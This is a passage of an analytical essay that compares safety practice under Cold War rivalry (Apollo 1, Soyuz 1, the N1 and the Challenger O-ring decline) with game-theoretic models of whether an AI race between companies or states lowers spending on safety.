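Still, more uncrewed flights would have been weaker evidence of reliability than they might seem. Two successes in a row give about 50% confidence that a rocket works at least 71% of the time, and ten raise that figure only to 93%, still far below 99.9%. The crew's safety depended much more on ground testing and on a small escape rocket that could pull the capsule away from a failing booster. All-up testing was a reasonable way to save time for a programme that could afford to test each stage thoroughly on the ground first.

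### The Apollo 1 fire

On 27 January 1967, Gus Grissom, Ed White and Roger Chaffee died in a fire inside their command module during a practice countdown on the launch pad. The rocket beneath them had no fuel, and nobody had classed the test as hazardous. The cabin was filled with pure oxygen at slightly above normal air pressure, in which ordinary materials burn fiercely, and it contained plenty of nylon netting, foam and Velcro. The hatch opened inwards, so the rising pressure held it shut.

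A minor electrical fault probably started the Apollo 1 fire. Better wiring would have made such a fault less likely, but the oxygen and flammable materials made the fire fatal. Engineers who tested components one at a time had no particular reason to notice the danger of that combination. The Air Force had learned a similar lesson when its missiles exploded in their silos. Apollo had spent enormous sums on making equipment work, but had given much less attention to what a small failure might cause on the ground.

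The danger was known. In August 1962 NASA had told North American to use pure oxygen, and its specifications required a design that would minimise the risk of fire. Jones notes that fires in pure oxygen had already killed people elsewhere. Yet Frank Borman, an astronaut who served on the review board, admitted that none of them had seriously considered a fire in the spacecraft. The earlier Mercury and Gemini capsules had also used pure oxygen, and their safe flights had probably made it seem harmless.

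News commentators and senators blamed the Apollo 1 fire on the race to land before 1970. This view has some support, since the review board found that North American had delivered the spacecraft with 113 significant engineering changes still to make. But NASA had chosen the pure-oxygen atmosphere more than four years before the fire, and recognising the test as dangerous would have taken very little time or money. The board also did not look hard for managerial causes. Almost all its members came from NASA, and Jones notes that Congress complained that nobody had investigated weaknesses in management. The fire is therefore weak evidence that the race caused the neglect of safety, and somewhat better evidence that a large reliability budget does not prevent such neglect.

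The board delivered its final report on 5 April 1967, and every member agreed to every finding, according to NASA (1967). It recommended that NASA keep trying to reach the Moon by 1969 but put safety ahead of the schedule, and Congress endorsed this. According to the Senate committee report excerpted in NASA's *Apollo 204 Review Board Summary* (1968), the board also determined that conditions during the test had been "extremely hazardous", and neither NASA nor the contractor had recognised this beforehand.

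North American redesigned the hatch so that it opened outwards within seconds, and replaced much of the flammable material. NASA filled the cabin with 60% oxygen and 40% nitrogen on the launch pad, and switched to low-pressure oxygen in flight. It also tightened control over design changes, because any change could invalidate earlier test results. Between June 1967 and July 1969, a board under Low met 90 times, approved 1,341 changes and rejected 356. Low recalled that its members gave a small piece of plastic for an astronaut's ballpoint pen the same technical scrutiny as a new hatch.

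In 1967 Congress created the Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel to review NASA's plans and advise the agency's head about hazards. The law allowed it up to nine members, no more than four of them NASA employees. The panel could not stop a launch or spend money on fixing the problems it found.

NASA had planned to fly the Apollo 1 crew in February 1967, but the first crewed Apollo flight took place almost 20 months later, in October 1968. The delay set the programme back less than it might seem, because the Saturn V did not fly until late 1967 and the lunar module was behind schedule anyway. Even so, NASA kept its astronauts on the ground for all that time while the race continued and its deadline approached. It could do so because Congress kept paying the workforce.

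### The same race with less money

The Soviet Union was in the same race and lost a cosmonaut three months after the Apollo fire. Vladimir Komarov took off in Soyuz 1, the first crewed flight of a new spacecraft, on 23 April 1967. The three uncrewed attempts before it had all gone wrong. One craft went off course on its return and destroyed itself, another never left the ground, and the third came back with a hole burned through its heat shield. Soviet leaders wanted a spectacular flight in which two spacecraft would dock and exchange crew members, and May Day was approaching. One of Komarov's solar panels failed to open soon after launch. He brought the capsule back into the atmosphere, but the main parachute did not come out of its container, the reserve tangled, and he died when the capsule hit the ground.

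Haste explains Soyuz 1 better than lack of money does. Soviet engineers had been in too much of a hurry to wait for a successful uncrewed test flight before launching Komarov. After his death, they flew six more uncrewed versions of the spacecraft before putting another cosmonaut in one, so they could evidently afford test flights. Crewed Soyuz flights resumed in October 1968, the same month as the first crewed Apollo flight. Because both countries paused, each lost less ground than it would have by pausing alone, although NASA could not have counted on a Soviet pause when it grounded its astronauts.

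Money explains more about the N1, the rocket meant to take cosmonauts to the Moon. Its first stage had 30 engines. Soviet engineers never fired the complete stage on the ground, because they had decided not to build a test stand big enough for it. Each engine could run only once, so they fired samples from every batch and flew the others untested. The N1 flew four times without a crew between February 1969 and November 1972, and failed each time while the first stage was running. The second failure destroyed its launch pad less than three weeks before Apollo 11 landed.

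Like the Saturn V, the N1 flew all-up from the start, but NASA had also built stands that could fire an entire Saturn V first stage with all five engines. Dunar and Waring put the cost of NASA's Mississippi test site, including its stands, railway and canal, at more than $315 million. The N1's designers were trying to avoid that kind of expense, and they found the first stage's faults in flight instead of in ground tests.

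Both countries were in the same race, so rivalry alone can't explain the difference between the two rockets. Money is the best single explanation, but not the only one. Soviet leaders did not approve a Moon landing until 1964, three years after Kennedy, and they divided the work among competing design bureaus. Sergei Korolev, the N1's chief designer, died in 1966. A richer programme might still have suffered from these problems. Money did not prevent the Apollo fire either, because the world's best-funded space programme overlooked a hazard that would have cost little to avoid.

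Apollo therefore suggests that competition between states can leave reliability intact under a fixed deadline if the government also pays for the extra testing. The Soviet case shows that a government in a race does not always pay for it. NASA itself soon had less money. Dunar and Waring report that the budget was fixed on Marshall's later projects, so performance and schedule had to be compromised instead.

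## NASA's safety organisation from the end of Apollo to Challenger

NASA cut its safety, reliability and quality staff by about 71% between 1970 and 1986. These cuts came after the United States had won the race to the Moon, so the *Challenger* accident is weak evidence that rivalry between states makes an agency neglect safety. Shrinking budgets, a promise to fly often and a belief that the Shuttle had finished its testing fit the dates better. But the Cold War still affected the Shuttle in the 1980s, mostly through military customers, and one NASA engineer traces the accident to a decision Apollo's leaders made during the Moon race.

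*Challenger* broke up because burning gas leaked through a joint in its right-hand booster rocket. The presidential commission that investigated the accident, chaired by William Rogers, realised after many hours of testimony that no witness had mentioned NASA's safety staff. In *The Silent Safety Program*, a chapter of its 1986 report, the Rogers Commission concluded that the safety programme NASA had built for Apollo had since become ineffective.

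### Few people and little independence

NASA's chief engineer was responsible for safety, reliability and quality across the agency, with a staff of 20. One staff member spent 25% of their time on the Shuttle's reliability and quality and another spent 10%, so headquarters had the equivalent of about a third of one full-time person on this work.

NASA's field centres had many more safety staff, but most of them answered to the managers whose work they were supposed to check. At the Marshall Space Flight Center, which was responsible for the boosters, the head of reliability and quality reported to the director who oversaw hardware development. At the Kennedy Space Center, most safety groups reported to the supervisors who had to get the Shuttle ready to fly, so anyone in those groups who wanted to delay a launch had to ask the people responsible for keeping it on schedule.

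Shuttle managers also received less information about safety problems. Until 1983 the centres had to report every problem with flight-critical hardware, and any trends, to the Shuttle programme's managers at the Johnson Space Center in Houston. In March 1983 the programme office dropped most of this requirement, keeping it only for parts that several elements of the Shuttle shared or that connected them. The change came from Johnson's own director of safety, reliability and quality, who later said that the old rules were not productive now that the Shuttle was in its operational phase. In 1984 and 1985 Marshall sent Johnson only one copy of its monthly problem reports, which went to a flight control engineer. Neither the programme manager nor Johnson's safety office received one.

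Engineers, managers and astronauts discussed hazards on a crew safety panel that met 24 times between 1974 and 1978. By 1980 it had effectively stopped working, and when its chairman retired the next year, NASA merged it into another panel that did not take over its duties. NASA had always expected to need the crew safety panel only until the test flights were over. The Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel, which Congress had created after the Apollo fire, was still active. It looked into the Shuttle's brakes, tyres and spare parts, but the Rogers Commission found no sign that it had ever examined the details of the booster joint.

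### Counting the safety staff

The best staff figures for the whole agency are in the House Committee on Science and Technology's *Investigation of the Challenger Accident* (1986). The best figures for Marshall are in NASA's *The Recovery*, another chapter of Dunar and Waring's history of the centre.

| Staff | Earlier | Later | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| All NASA employees | about 36,000 (undated) | about 22,000 (1986) | 39% |
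| NASA safety, reliability and quality staff | about 1,700 (1970) | about 500 (1986) | 71% |
| Marshall quality staff | 629 (1965) | 88 (1985) | 86% |

The 1970 figure is calculated from the committee's statement that 500 people represented a 71% reduction. Safety staff therefore fell both in number and as a share of NASA's workforce, from very roughly 5% to a little over 2%. At Marshall, the safety and quality staff was still shrinking in the 1980s while the number of flights was rising.

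These counts overstate how much checking disappeared. In 1965 Marshall's quality laboratory tested hardware the centre had built itself. In the 1970s contractors took over most quality work, and NASA relied on military inspectors to watch them. Some contractors told the House Committee on Science and Technology that their own safety and quality staffs had grown. At Rocketdyne, which made the Shuttle's main engines, the quality staff had reached nearly 40% the size of the manufacturing staff.

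NASA was losing its ability to judge its contractors' work, which the 10 percent rule had been meant to protect during Apollo. The agency told the committee that its staff cuts had not caused it to miss any quality checkpoint relevant to the accident, but the committee disagreed. A quality representative at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, had signed off tests of how temperature affected the joint's seals, although nobody had ever carried them out.

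### The O-ring seals

Thiokol built each booster in Utah and sent it by rail in segments to Florida, where workers connected the segments at "field joints". Each joint had two rubber O-rings, about a quarter of an inch thick, to hold in the burning gas. The second O-ring was a backup for the first, and a layer of putty protected both from the heat. Thiokol had won the contract in 1973 mainly on cost. The Rogers Commission's *An Accident Rooted in History* (1986) reports that NASA's evaluators had ranked Thiokol last of four bidders on design and development, but thought the technical faults in its proposal would be cheap to correct.

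In a 1977 test, engineers filled a booster case with water at high pressure. They expected the pressure to squeeze the joint tighter, but the joint opened. Two Marshall engineers, Leon Ray and John Miller, warned in January 1978 that hot gas might leak through it and cause a "catastrophic failure". A year later they called Thiokol's position on the design "completely unacceptable". Thiokol did not think the test had revealed a serious flaw, and Marshall's managers sided with the company because no gas had leaked when Thiokol fired complete motors on the ground. In 1980 a NASA committee certifying the Shuttle for flight asked for more firings, at temperatures from 40 to 90°F. NASA replied that the tests already done or planned were enough.

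Hot gas first damaged an O-ring in flight on the second Shuttle mission, in November 1981. In December 1982 Marshall accepted that the second O-ring might not work as a backup, and reclassified the joint as a part whose failure alone could destroy the Shuttle. Most of the problem reports still listed the joint as having a backup, some of them five weeks after the Challenger accident.

The first nine flights had only one case of field-joint damage. The Rogers Commission counted damage on more than half of the missions from the tenth flight, in early 1984, onward. NASA's *The Challenger Accident*, also from the Marshall history, gives flight-by-flight figures that imply a lower rate of about six in fifteen. Either increase should have led someone to ask what had changed.

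Several things had changed, including a safety test in which technicians pumped nitrogen between the two O-rings of an assembled joint to see whether they leaked. Engineers raised the pressure because a new putty could hide a bad seal, but the higher pressure also blew holes in the putty that could direct jets of hot gas onto the rings. The pattern was clearest in the joint between the booster and its nozzle, where 12% of flights had damage when technicians tested at 50 pounds per square inch, 56% at 100 and 88% at 200. Nobody made this comparison before the accident. Wiley Bunn, Marshall's head of reliability and quality, said afterwards that once someone assembled the data properly, it "just jumps off the page at you".

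NASA loosened its standards as the damage continued. The original design did not allow for any O-ring erosion. In 1984, after damage on the tenth flight, Marshall's engineers calculated that an O-ring on the next flight might lose up to 0.090 inches. They recommended flying because a ring missing 0.095 inches had held in the laboratory. In April 1985 one nozzle joint lost 0.171 inches from its first O-ring, more than twice the predicted maximum, and the backup was damaged too. Marshall imposed a launch constraint, which forbids flying until someone has fixed a problem or shown it to be safe. The booster project's manager waived it for every flight up to and including *Challenger*'s.

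In August 1985 Thiokol and Marshall briefed officials at NASA headquarters on the history of the damage. They recommended speeding up work on a better joint, but said it was safe to keep flying in the meantime. Thiokol had five engineers working full time on the problem, out of about 2,500.

On a call the evening before the launch, Thiokol's engineers recommended waiting until the temperature reached at least 53°F, the lowest at which a Shuttle had flown. The forecast for launch time was 29°F. Nobody had invited a safety representative to the call. The discussion focused on two earlier flights, one with severe field-joint damage at 53°F and one with some damage at 75°F. Marshall's managers took the second as proof that temperature was not the cause. Neither side had plotted all 24 previous flights. Only three of the 20 flights at 66°F or warmer had field-joint damage, but all four of the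 colder ones did. If temperature had made no difference, the chance of the four coldest flights all being among the seven damaged ones would have been about 1 in 300. Thiokol's managers eventually overruled their engineers and recommended launching.

Investigators disagreed about why this happened. The commission put much of the blame on poor communication. The House Committee on Science and Technology thought that the information had reached every level of management and that senior people had made bad technical decisions with it for years. NASA's Marshall history argues that the managers had studied the joint and sincerely believed it was safe. Bunn said that his office lacked the resources to repeat the laboratories' research, so it accepted their conclusions. A larger safety office might have accepted them too, but someone outside the booster project with time to count could have spotted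 the trend without a laboratory.

### Feynman and Vaughan on accepting risk

Richard Feynman, a Nobel-winning physicist on the commission, asked people at NASA how likely they were to lose a Shuttle on any one flight. Jones quotes his finding that working engineers estimated around 1 in 100 and managers around 1 in 100,000. At the 24 flights a year NASA was aiming for, the engineers' figure implied losing a Shuttle about every four years, and the managers' figure about every 4,000 years.

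The Shuttle's record could not settle the matter, because even with a 1 in 100 chance of disaster on each flight, 24 flights in a row would succeed 79% of the time. Feynman pointed out that 121 of nearly 2,900 earlier rocket flights had failed, or about 1 in 25. NASA officials answered that those rockets had carried no crew, and that for a crewed vehicle the probability of success was "necessarily very close to 1.0", which assumed what they needed to show. Feynman suggested that managers might be exaggerating to protect NASA's funding, or might sincerely believe their figure because they talked so little with their engineers. When *Columbia* broke up in 2003, NASA had lost two Shuttles in 113 flights.

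Feynman also noticed that each successful flight with a damaged O-ring was treated as a reason to fly again. The sociologist Diane Vaughan studied this process at length and called it the "normalization of deviance", a term now widely used in safety research. People come to treat a warning sign as normal because nothing terrible has followed it so far. By late 1985 Marshall was telling headquarters that O-ring damage was within previous experience. Its problem-tracking system listed the problem as closed on 23 January 1986, five days before the launch, although nobody had fixed the joint.

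According to Jones' summary of her work, Vaughan thought difficult goals and limited resources had turned Apollo's safety culture into what she called a "culture of production". Her explanation does not depend on a foreign rival. Competition with a rival could create the same conditions, but only if it led the government to set difficult goals without also providing the kind of resources it had given Apollo.

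### Money, rivals, flight rates and the "operational" Shuttle

Falling budgets could explain the early part of the decline, because NASA's share of federal spending was still shrinking in the early 1970s. NASA chose Thiokol largely on cost. To save money on testing the booster, Marshall moved from testing each part separately towards testing whole motors. Apollo had also flown complete rockets early, but it had paid for thorough ground tests first. George Hardy, who had managed the booster project at Marshall, said its tests had been too few and too mild.

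Budgets alone cannot explain these changes. NASA's managers made a choice about priorities when they cut safety staff much faster than the workforce as a whole. Sending problem reports to Houston also cost very little.

The end of a race can itself leave an agency short of money. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Why The Accident Occurred* (2003) argues that when the Cold War ended, NASA lost its strongest political justification and could no longer get budget increases, but kept its ambitious plans. The Shuttle programme lost 40% of its purchasing power in about a decade. By 2003, schedule pressure and a silent safety programme had returned. Both Shuttle losses happened when NASA had less money and no race to win, although a handful of accidents cannot establish a general rule.

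The Cold War was still going on in 1986, so rivalry could have affected *Challenger* in other ways. According to the House Committee on Science and Technology, Congress and the White House wanted the Shuttle to launch most of the "Free World's" payloads at an internationally competitive price. That was mainly competition for customers in friendly countries, so the pressure was commercial even though it came from governments. Rumours also circulated that the White House had pushed for a launch on 28 January so that the first teacher in space would be in orbit during the president's State of the Union address, but NASA's Marshall history calls them groundless.

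Military demand is a more plausible link between geopolitical competition and the Challenger accident. The Air Force and the intelligence agencies relied on the Shuttle to launch satellites. NASA began looking for a second supplier of booster motors partly because Congress wanted a steady supply for these missions. It announced the bidding rules in December 1985, when Thiokol's contract was coming up for renewal. Thiokol's managers therefore had a reason to please NASA a month later, when Marshall challenged their advice not to launch. It is unknown whether this affected their decision.

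Cold War military demand also helped to pay for a promising repair to the booster joint. In 1982 NASA began developing a lighter booster case so that the Shuttle could carry heavier military payloads. The new case had a steel lip that stopped the joint from opening. In July 1985 Marshall ordered 72 ordinary steel segments with the same lip, and the next month it told headquarters it could introduce the change in about 27 months. NASA kept flying the old joint in the meantime.

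The safety problems in the last few years before the *Challenger* accident are very consistent with pressure to meet the flight rate NASA had promised. The agency wanted to fly the Shuttle 24 times a year, as many missions as it had flown in total before the accident, mainly to bring down the cost of each flight. The House Committee on Science and Technology concluded that this goal "directly contributed to unsafe launch operations". Some launch workers went weeks without a day off, often on 11- or 12-hour shifts, and fatigue contributed to a dangerous mistake on the mission just before the accident. Technicians were taking parts out of one Shuttle to repair another. In 1985, a Thiokol engineer had proposed a possible short-term fix for the booster joint, which he told the committee would probably have delayed deliveries by a month or two.

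Thiokol's contract gave it little reason to accept such a delay. From July 1983 its fee depended on keeping costs down, with penalties for late deliveries and for failures in flight. Thiokol was in line for a fee of around $75 million at the time of the accident, and NASA had never penalised it for the damaged O-rings. The penalty for the worst kind of failure was $10 million, or about 13% of that fee. (The Marshall history also quotes a comparison in which a contractor could earn up to 14% of a contract's value for low costs and prompt work, but only 1% for safety. In the committee's report, those figures belong to a different contract, for preparing the Shuttle for launch.)

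The belief that the Shuttle was "operational" is the most clearly documented. NASA declared it operational in 1982, after four test flights, as though it were now more like an airliner than an experiment. The safety director explicitly cited this status to explain the cut in problem reports in 1983. The crew safety panel had lapsed even before the declaration, because NASA did not expect to need it once test flights were over. Richard Truly, who ran NASA's spaceflight office after the accident, doubted that the label had "fooled anybody within the program", but it still changed the paperwork.

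Lack of money best explains the decline in NASA's safety work in the 1970s. The flight rate and the "operational" label best explain what happened after 1982, though the two are hard to separate because NASA had to be able to call the Shuttle operational to sell frequent flights. Rivalry between states contributed to the demand for launches, but little in the record links it directly to the weakening of safety work.

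### Jones's case against Apollo's leaders

Jones (2021) argues in *The Challenger tragedy was caused by an Apollo mistake, terminating risk analysis* that the damage began during the space race, and blames NASA's leaders for giving up numerical estimates of risk in the 1960s. General Electric had calculated a less than 5% chance of a successful Moon landing. The head of NASA feared that publishing such numbers "could do irreparable harm", and the agency stopped producing them.

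NASA used failure mode and effects analysis. Engineers asked how each part could fail and what would happen next, and paid most attention to the worst cases. The analysis shows a designer which parts are critical but not how likely they are to fail. It put the booster joint on a list of critical items, along with many other parts, without showing whether the joint was more dangerous than the rest. By the 1970s the armed forces and the nuclear industry were routinely calculating probabilities of failure, but NASA was not.

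Jones argues that the Shuttle's designers therefore accepted dangers they had never measured. They placed the crew beside the boosters instead of above them, and gave the crew no means of escape during launch. After *Challenger*, NASA calculated that the chance of losing a Shuttle was roughly 1 in 100, close to what its engineers had told Feynman.

If Jones is right, rivalry did some harm that appeared only years later. Apollo depended on public support, so an alarming risk estimate threatened the whole programme, and leaders in a race had more reason than most to suppress it. This would also explain how safety could suffer while spending on it was high.

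The estimate is the weakest part of the argument. Jones himself called it incorrect in an earlier paper, from 2015, and said that engineers had assumed overly pessimistic component failure rates. Apollo landed on the Moon in six of seven attempts. If the chance of success had been 5% per attempt, the odds of doing that well would have been about one in ten million. NASA's leaders were therefore right to distrust the number. But a bad estimate was a reason to improve the method, and after the Moon landing NASA had well over a decade to do so without the pressure of a race.

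Better risk estimates might not have changed the Shuttle as much as Jones suggests. The House Committee on Science and Technology found that the original designers had considered ways for the crew to escape, and that escape during the climb to orbit still looked infeasible in 1986. Jones's explanation accounts more convincingly for the managers' belief in odds of 1 in 100,000, which a serious calculation would have challenged. It explains less about the O-rings, because counting the damaged joints would have revealed the trend in damage without estimating the Shuttle's overall risk.

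## The argument that racing lowers spending on safety

The missile and space programmes offer only a few cases, and none of them clearly shows a race draining money from safety. Many economists and AI researchers still expect an AI race to do so. They argue from incentives instead of history, and their argument has three premises:

1. Safety costs speed. Money, staff or computing power spent on safety is lost to faster progress (the speed–safety trade-off).
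2. Arriving first brings a prize, which gives each developer an extra reason to hurry (the contest effect).
3. Part of the danger created by one developer's speed falls on others (the hazard externality).

If all three are true, each developer takes less care than the developers would choose if they decided together. This conclusion is about the share of their resources that developers spend on safety, so the total amount they spend on it could still rise.

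### Safety costs speed

The trade-off is clearest for computing power. Gan (2026) points out in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* that AI companies use the same chips to serve customers, train stronger models and run safety experiments. In an earlier model of an AI race, *To regulate or not* (2019), safe developers pay a cost that unsafe ones avoid, and they also move more slowly.

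*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) cites the 2024 resignations of several prominent safety researchers at leading AI companies, who worried that release dates were taking priority over safety. Those were commercial release dates, so the resignations are weak evidence about rivalry between states.

A developer can also reduce safety without changing what it spends. *Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (Polborn, 2025) treats safety as restrictions on what an AI may do independently. The restrictions cost nothing to impose, but they make the AI less useful. A company that lifts them to keep up with a rival becomes less safe, but the change would not appear in its spending figures.

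The assumed trade-off between safety and speed is weakest when the budget can grow, as it did during Apollo, or when safety work also saves time, as much of Apollo's testing did. Some AI safety research also improves performance, so the trade-off applies mainly to the rest.

### Arriving first brings a prize

*AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) lists several good reasons to think that an early lead benefits a company. More users generate more data for improving its models, better models can help it build the next ones faster, and customers find it hard to leave an AI system that has learned their habits.

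Advocates of racing describe a much larger prize for states. They expect the first country with artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI at least as capable as the best humans in every cognitive field, to gain a "decisive strategic advantage", or enough power to dominate every other country. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, doubt that being first would be enough. A country with very advanced AI might overwhelm one that had only today's systems, but not one that was a few months behind. In their illustration, a country might need AI at capability level 30 while its rival was still at level 15 to gain such an advantage.

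Such a lead would be hard to keep. Catching up may be cheaper than advancing the frontier, partly because a follower can train its own model on the leader's outputs. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also think that AI companies can't currently stop a determined state from stealing their models. A country that feared domination might sabotage or bomb its rival's data centres.

These doubts are reasonable, but governments act on what they believe is at stake. A government that thinks coming second means subjugation will hurry even if it is wrong. America's AI strategy already calls victory imperative.

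How much a small lead improves the odds of winning can affect safety more than the size of the prize does. In Polborn's model, a player's chance of winning is its strength raised to a power α, divided by the sum of the same quantity for all players. If one of two rivals is 1% stronger than the other, its chance of winning is about 50.2% when α is 1 and about 73% when α is 100. Polborn shows that when α is high enough, every player drops all its restrictions, even if each values winning far less than avoiding a catastrophe, because taking a tiny extra risk greatly improves its odds.

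### The harm falls partly on others

Who bears the harm depends on the technology. NASA and the Air Force lost their own people and missiles in the Apollo 1 fire and the silo explosions, so both had strong reasons to prevent a repeat. *To regulate or not* similarly assumes that the risk from AI falls on the unsafe developer. Choi and colleagues assume that a company bears only part of the harm it causes. In most models of AI catastrophe, one developer's disaster ruins everyone, but each developer considers only its own losses.

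*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* concludes that players race as if there were no risk of a shared catastrophe, however large that risk is. Caution gains a developer little if its rivals would cause the same disaster anyway. This reasoning is much weaker for a leading developer whose caution would noticeably reduce the danger, or whose rivals would slow down in response.

Competition can also make developers wait. In the model by Choi and colleagues, two companies have technologies that may share the same flaw, and each can learn from the other's release whether its own product is safe. If their private tests are poor, too few companies release early, because each would prefer its rival to be the test case. This requires a harm that the company that waits would survive, so it might apply to a faulty medical chatbot, but hardly to a loss of control that affects the whole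 world.

### Leads and enmity

*Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents one of the earliest formal models of an AI race. Each team has a capability and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score builds the first AI. That team's project succeeds with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

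A team's payoff is 1 if it wins and succeeds, and 0 if anyone causes a disaster. If a rival wins and succeeds, the team's payoff is 1 − e, where e is "enmity", or how much the team minds a rival winning. A team with e = 0 doesn't care who builds the AI, while a team with e = 1 considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose there are two teams, each knows the other's capability, and the leader is ahead by Δ. If the leader chooses safety s, the follower can win only by choosing a safety level below s − Δ. It then has two options:

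- It can undercut the leader, for a payoff of just under s − Δ.
- It can let the leader win, for a payoff of s(1 − e).

The follower gains from undercutting the leader only if s − Δ is greater than s(1 − e), which simplifies to s > Δ/e. The leader can therefore choose a safety level of Δ/e, up to a maximum of 1, without giving the follower a reason to take more risk.

| Lead (Δ) | Leader's safety if e = 0.5 | Leader's safety if e = 1 |
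|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |

With a lead of 0.2, doubling enmity from 0.5 to 1 halves the leader's safety from 0.4 to 0.2 and raises the chance of disaster from 60% to 80%. If the leader chose 0.6 instead of 0.4 when enmity is 0.5, the follower could win with a safety level just under 0.4. Its expected payoff would also be just under 0.4, compared with 0.3 (0.6 × 0.5) if it let the leader win.

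In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, enmity is how bad a team considers a rival's victory compared with a catastrophe. Geopolitics can raise enmity because a government may think a foreign victory nearly as bad as a catastrophe, whereas a company that loses to another company loses customers. Armstrong and colleagues suggest reducing enmity by building trust between nations, sharing discoveries or merging projects. A race does not always reduce safety in their model, since a leader whose lead is at least as large as its rival's enmity can be completely safe without losing the race.

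Some people argue that their country should race because a big lead would give it time to be careful. The formula supports the claim that a bigger lead allows more safety. But it treats capability as fixed, so it leaves out what a country sacrifices to get further ahead and how its rival responds.

Armstrong and colleagues also calculate the average chance of disaster when each team's capability is drawn at random, evenly between 0 and 1. If everyone knows all the capabilities, their formula gives a 42% chance with two teams at e = 0.5 and 67% at e = 1. With five teams at e = 1, the chance rises to 83% because the top two teams are usually closer in capability. With two teams at e = 1, the chance would be 50% if neither knew its own or the other's capability.

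This model shows why a close and hostile race leads to risk-taking. But it treats safety as a level of precaution and gives the teams no budgets, so it cannot show what happens to safety when rivalry also brings in more money.

### More rivals and more resources

In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) model companies that divide their resources between speed, which improves their chance of reaching AGI first, and safety, which reduces the risk of doom but slows them down. When the same total is split among more companies, more of it goes to speed. In this case racing reduces both safety's share of resources and the amount devoted to it, because the total is fixed.

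In these results, giving each company more resources always brings AGI sooner, but the effect on the risk of doom depends on the number of companies. Below a critical number, companies expect to benefit from achieving AGI, and extra resources can make it safer because companies can do more safety work while also developing faster. Above that number, extra resources increase the risk.

Above the critical number, companies race even though they expect AGI to do them more harm than good. Wioletta Dziuda explained to UChicago Harris (2026), the public policy school where she works, that a catastrophe would hurt a company whether or not it raced, so it "may as well participate and hope to be the one that wins".

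If the same reasoning applies to countries, government money prompted by a foreign rival could improve safety when there are few developers and worsen it when there are many. It is unclear whether today's AI industry has few enough developers for the money to improve safety. The model also describes companies, and a government that funds a national champion may not value safety the way a company does.

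Polborn's earlier model has almost the opposite result for the number of developers. A single developer is safest, but two can be the worst case, and adding more makes each one less reckless. With many developers, a small gain in strength is less likely to change who wins. The reward for taking slightly more risk contains the factor (N − 1)/N², where N is the number of developers, which falls from 0.25 with two developers to about 0.19 with four. The result holds when developers value the prize much less than they fear a catastrophe.

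The disagreement matters for the contest between the United States and China, which has two main states but several companies on each side. If races are most dangerous with two competitors, the rivalry between the governments is especially dangerous. If each additional developer increases the danger, competition among American companies could add as much risk as China does. The models' results are much more consistent in showing that danger rises when players care more about winning and when a small advantage is more likely to decide the race.

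### When rivals slow down together

At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said he thought he would support a pause if every competitor paused too. Dario Amodei of Anthropic agreed but added that "it's very hard to have an enforceable agreement". In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) start from this exchange and ask when self-interested rivals would slow down.

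The same two economists, Fudenberg and Koh, give the clearest answer in a later paper, *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (2026). In their model, two companies each choose how fast to advance, from a complete pause up to a maximum speed of 1. Safety advances by itself at a speed g, which is below 1. If the leading company's capability is above the safety threshold, both companies risk a disaster that would end their profits. "Pacing" means advancing only as fast as safety does.

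In the model, a company's profit grows at a rate α with its own capability and shrinks at a rate β with its rival's. A company that paces gives up 1 − g of its speed. If only one company paces, it loses (1 − g)α in profit growth. If both pace, each loses only (1 − g)(α − β), because its rival's slower progress partly makes up for its own. In the simplest version of the model, the risk of disaster is constant whenever capability is above the threshold, and the companies weigh these losses against that risk.

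Suppose that α is 2, β is 1 and g is 0.5. The two losses are then 1 and 0.5, and the outcome depends on the rate at which disasters occur:

| Disaster rate | Outcome |
|---|---|
| Below 0.5 | Both companies race, because permanent joint pacing is not stable |
| 0.5 to 1 | Racing and pacing are both stable |
| Above 1 | Pacing is stable, but racing at every stage is not |

In the middle range, each company would prefer that both slow down, but neither gains by slowing down against a rival that always races. If β rises to 1.5, the middle range widens to between 0.25 and 1. Stronger rivalry therefore makes a joint slowdown worthwhile at lower levels of risk, because each company gains less when both race, but it doesn't make slowing down alone more attractive. Rivalry has no such benefit in Armstrong and colleagues' model, because the teams choose once and cannot respond to each other's restraint.

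Faster safety progress also helps. If g rises from 0.5 to 0.9 in the original example, the boundaries fall to 0.1 and 0.2, because pacing now requires giving up much less speed. Spending on safety could therefore encourage restraint as well as reduce the danger directly. But Fudenberg and Koh treat the speed of safety progress as given, so their model cannot show whether rivals would fund faster progress.

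More information can raise or lower the danger of a race. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, knowing more about capabilities tends to increase the danger. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, hiding new models until their release makes pacing harder to sustain, because a company can build up a lead before its rival notices. *Racing to Ruin* shows that if companies learn too slowly that a rival has stopped, they may race until disaster is certain. But in the same paper, quicker detection can backfire when companies only partly trust each other, because each may wait for proof that its rival has stopped before stopping itself.

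Fudenberg and Koh say that both models might also apply to competition between the United States and China. Others describe it as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing, whatever the other does. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, published by the American think tank RAND, starts with a game in which both countries would grow most by cooperating, but each chooses to sabotage the other.

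Whether an AI race is a prisoner's dilemma depends largely on whether each country would rather race than let a rival win unopposed. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum illustrate the usual view that it is one with payoffs of 3 each if neither country races and 2 each if both do. A country that races alone gets 4 and its rival gets 0. They lower the payoff for a two-sided race from 2 to 1 to reflect the risk of catastrophe, but racing is still better than getting 0. If a race were worse than losing, each country would prefer to hold back even if its rival raced. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum leave that possibility open and argue that a country can influence whether its rival races.

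### How much faster racing is

Gan's model is an attempt to quantify the argument. It covers a "takeoff" period, from AI that can automate machine learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. In the model, three American companies each divide their computing power among customers, capability research and safety research. Safety research always gets 5%, and each company chooses how much goes to capability research.

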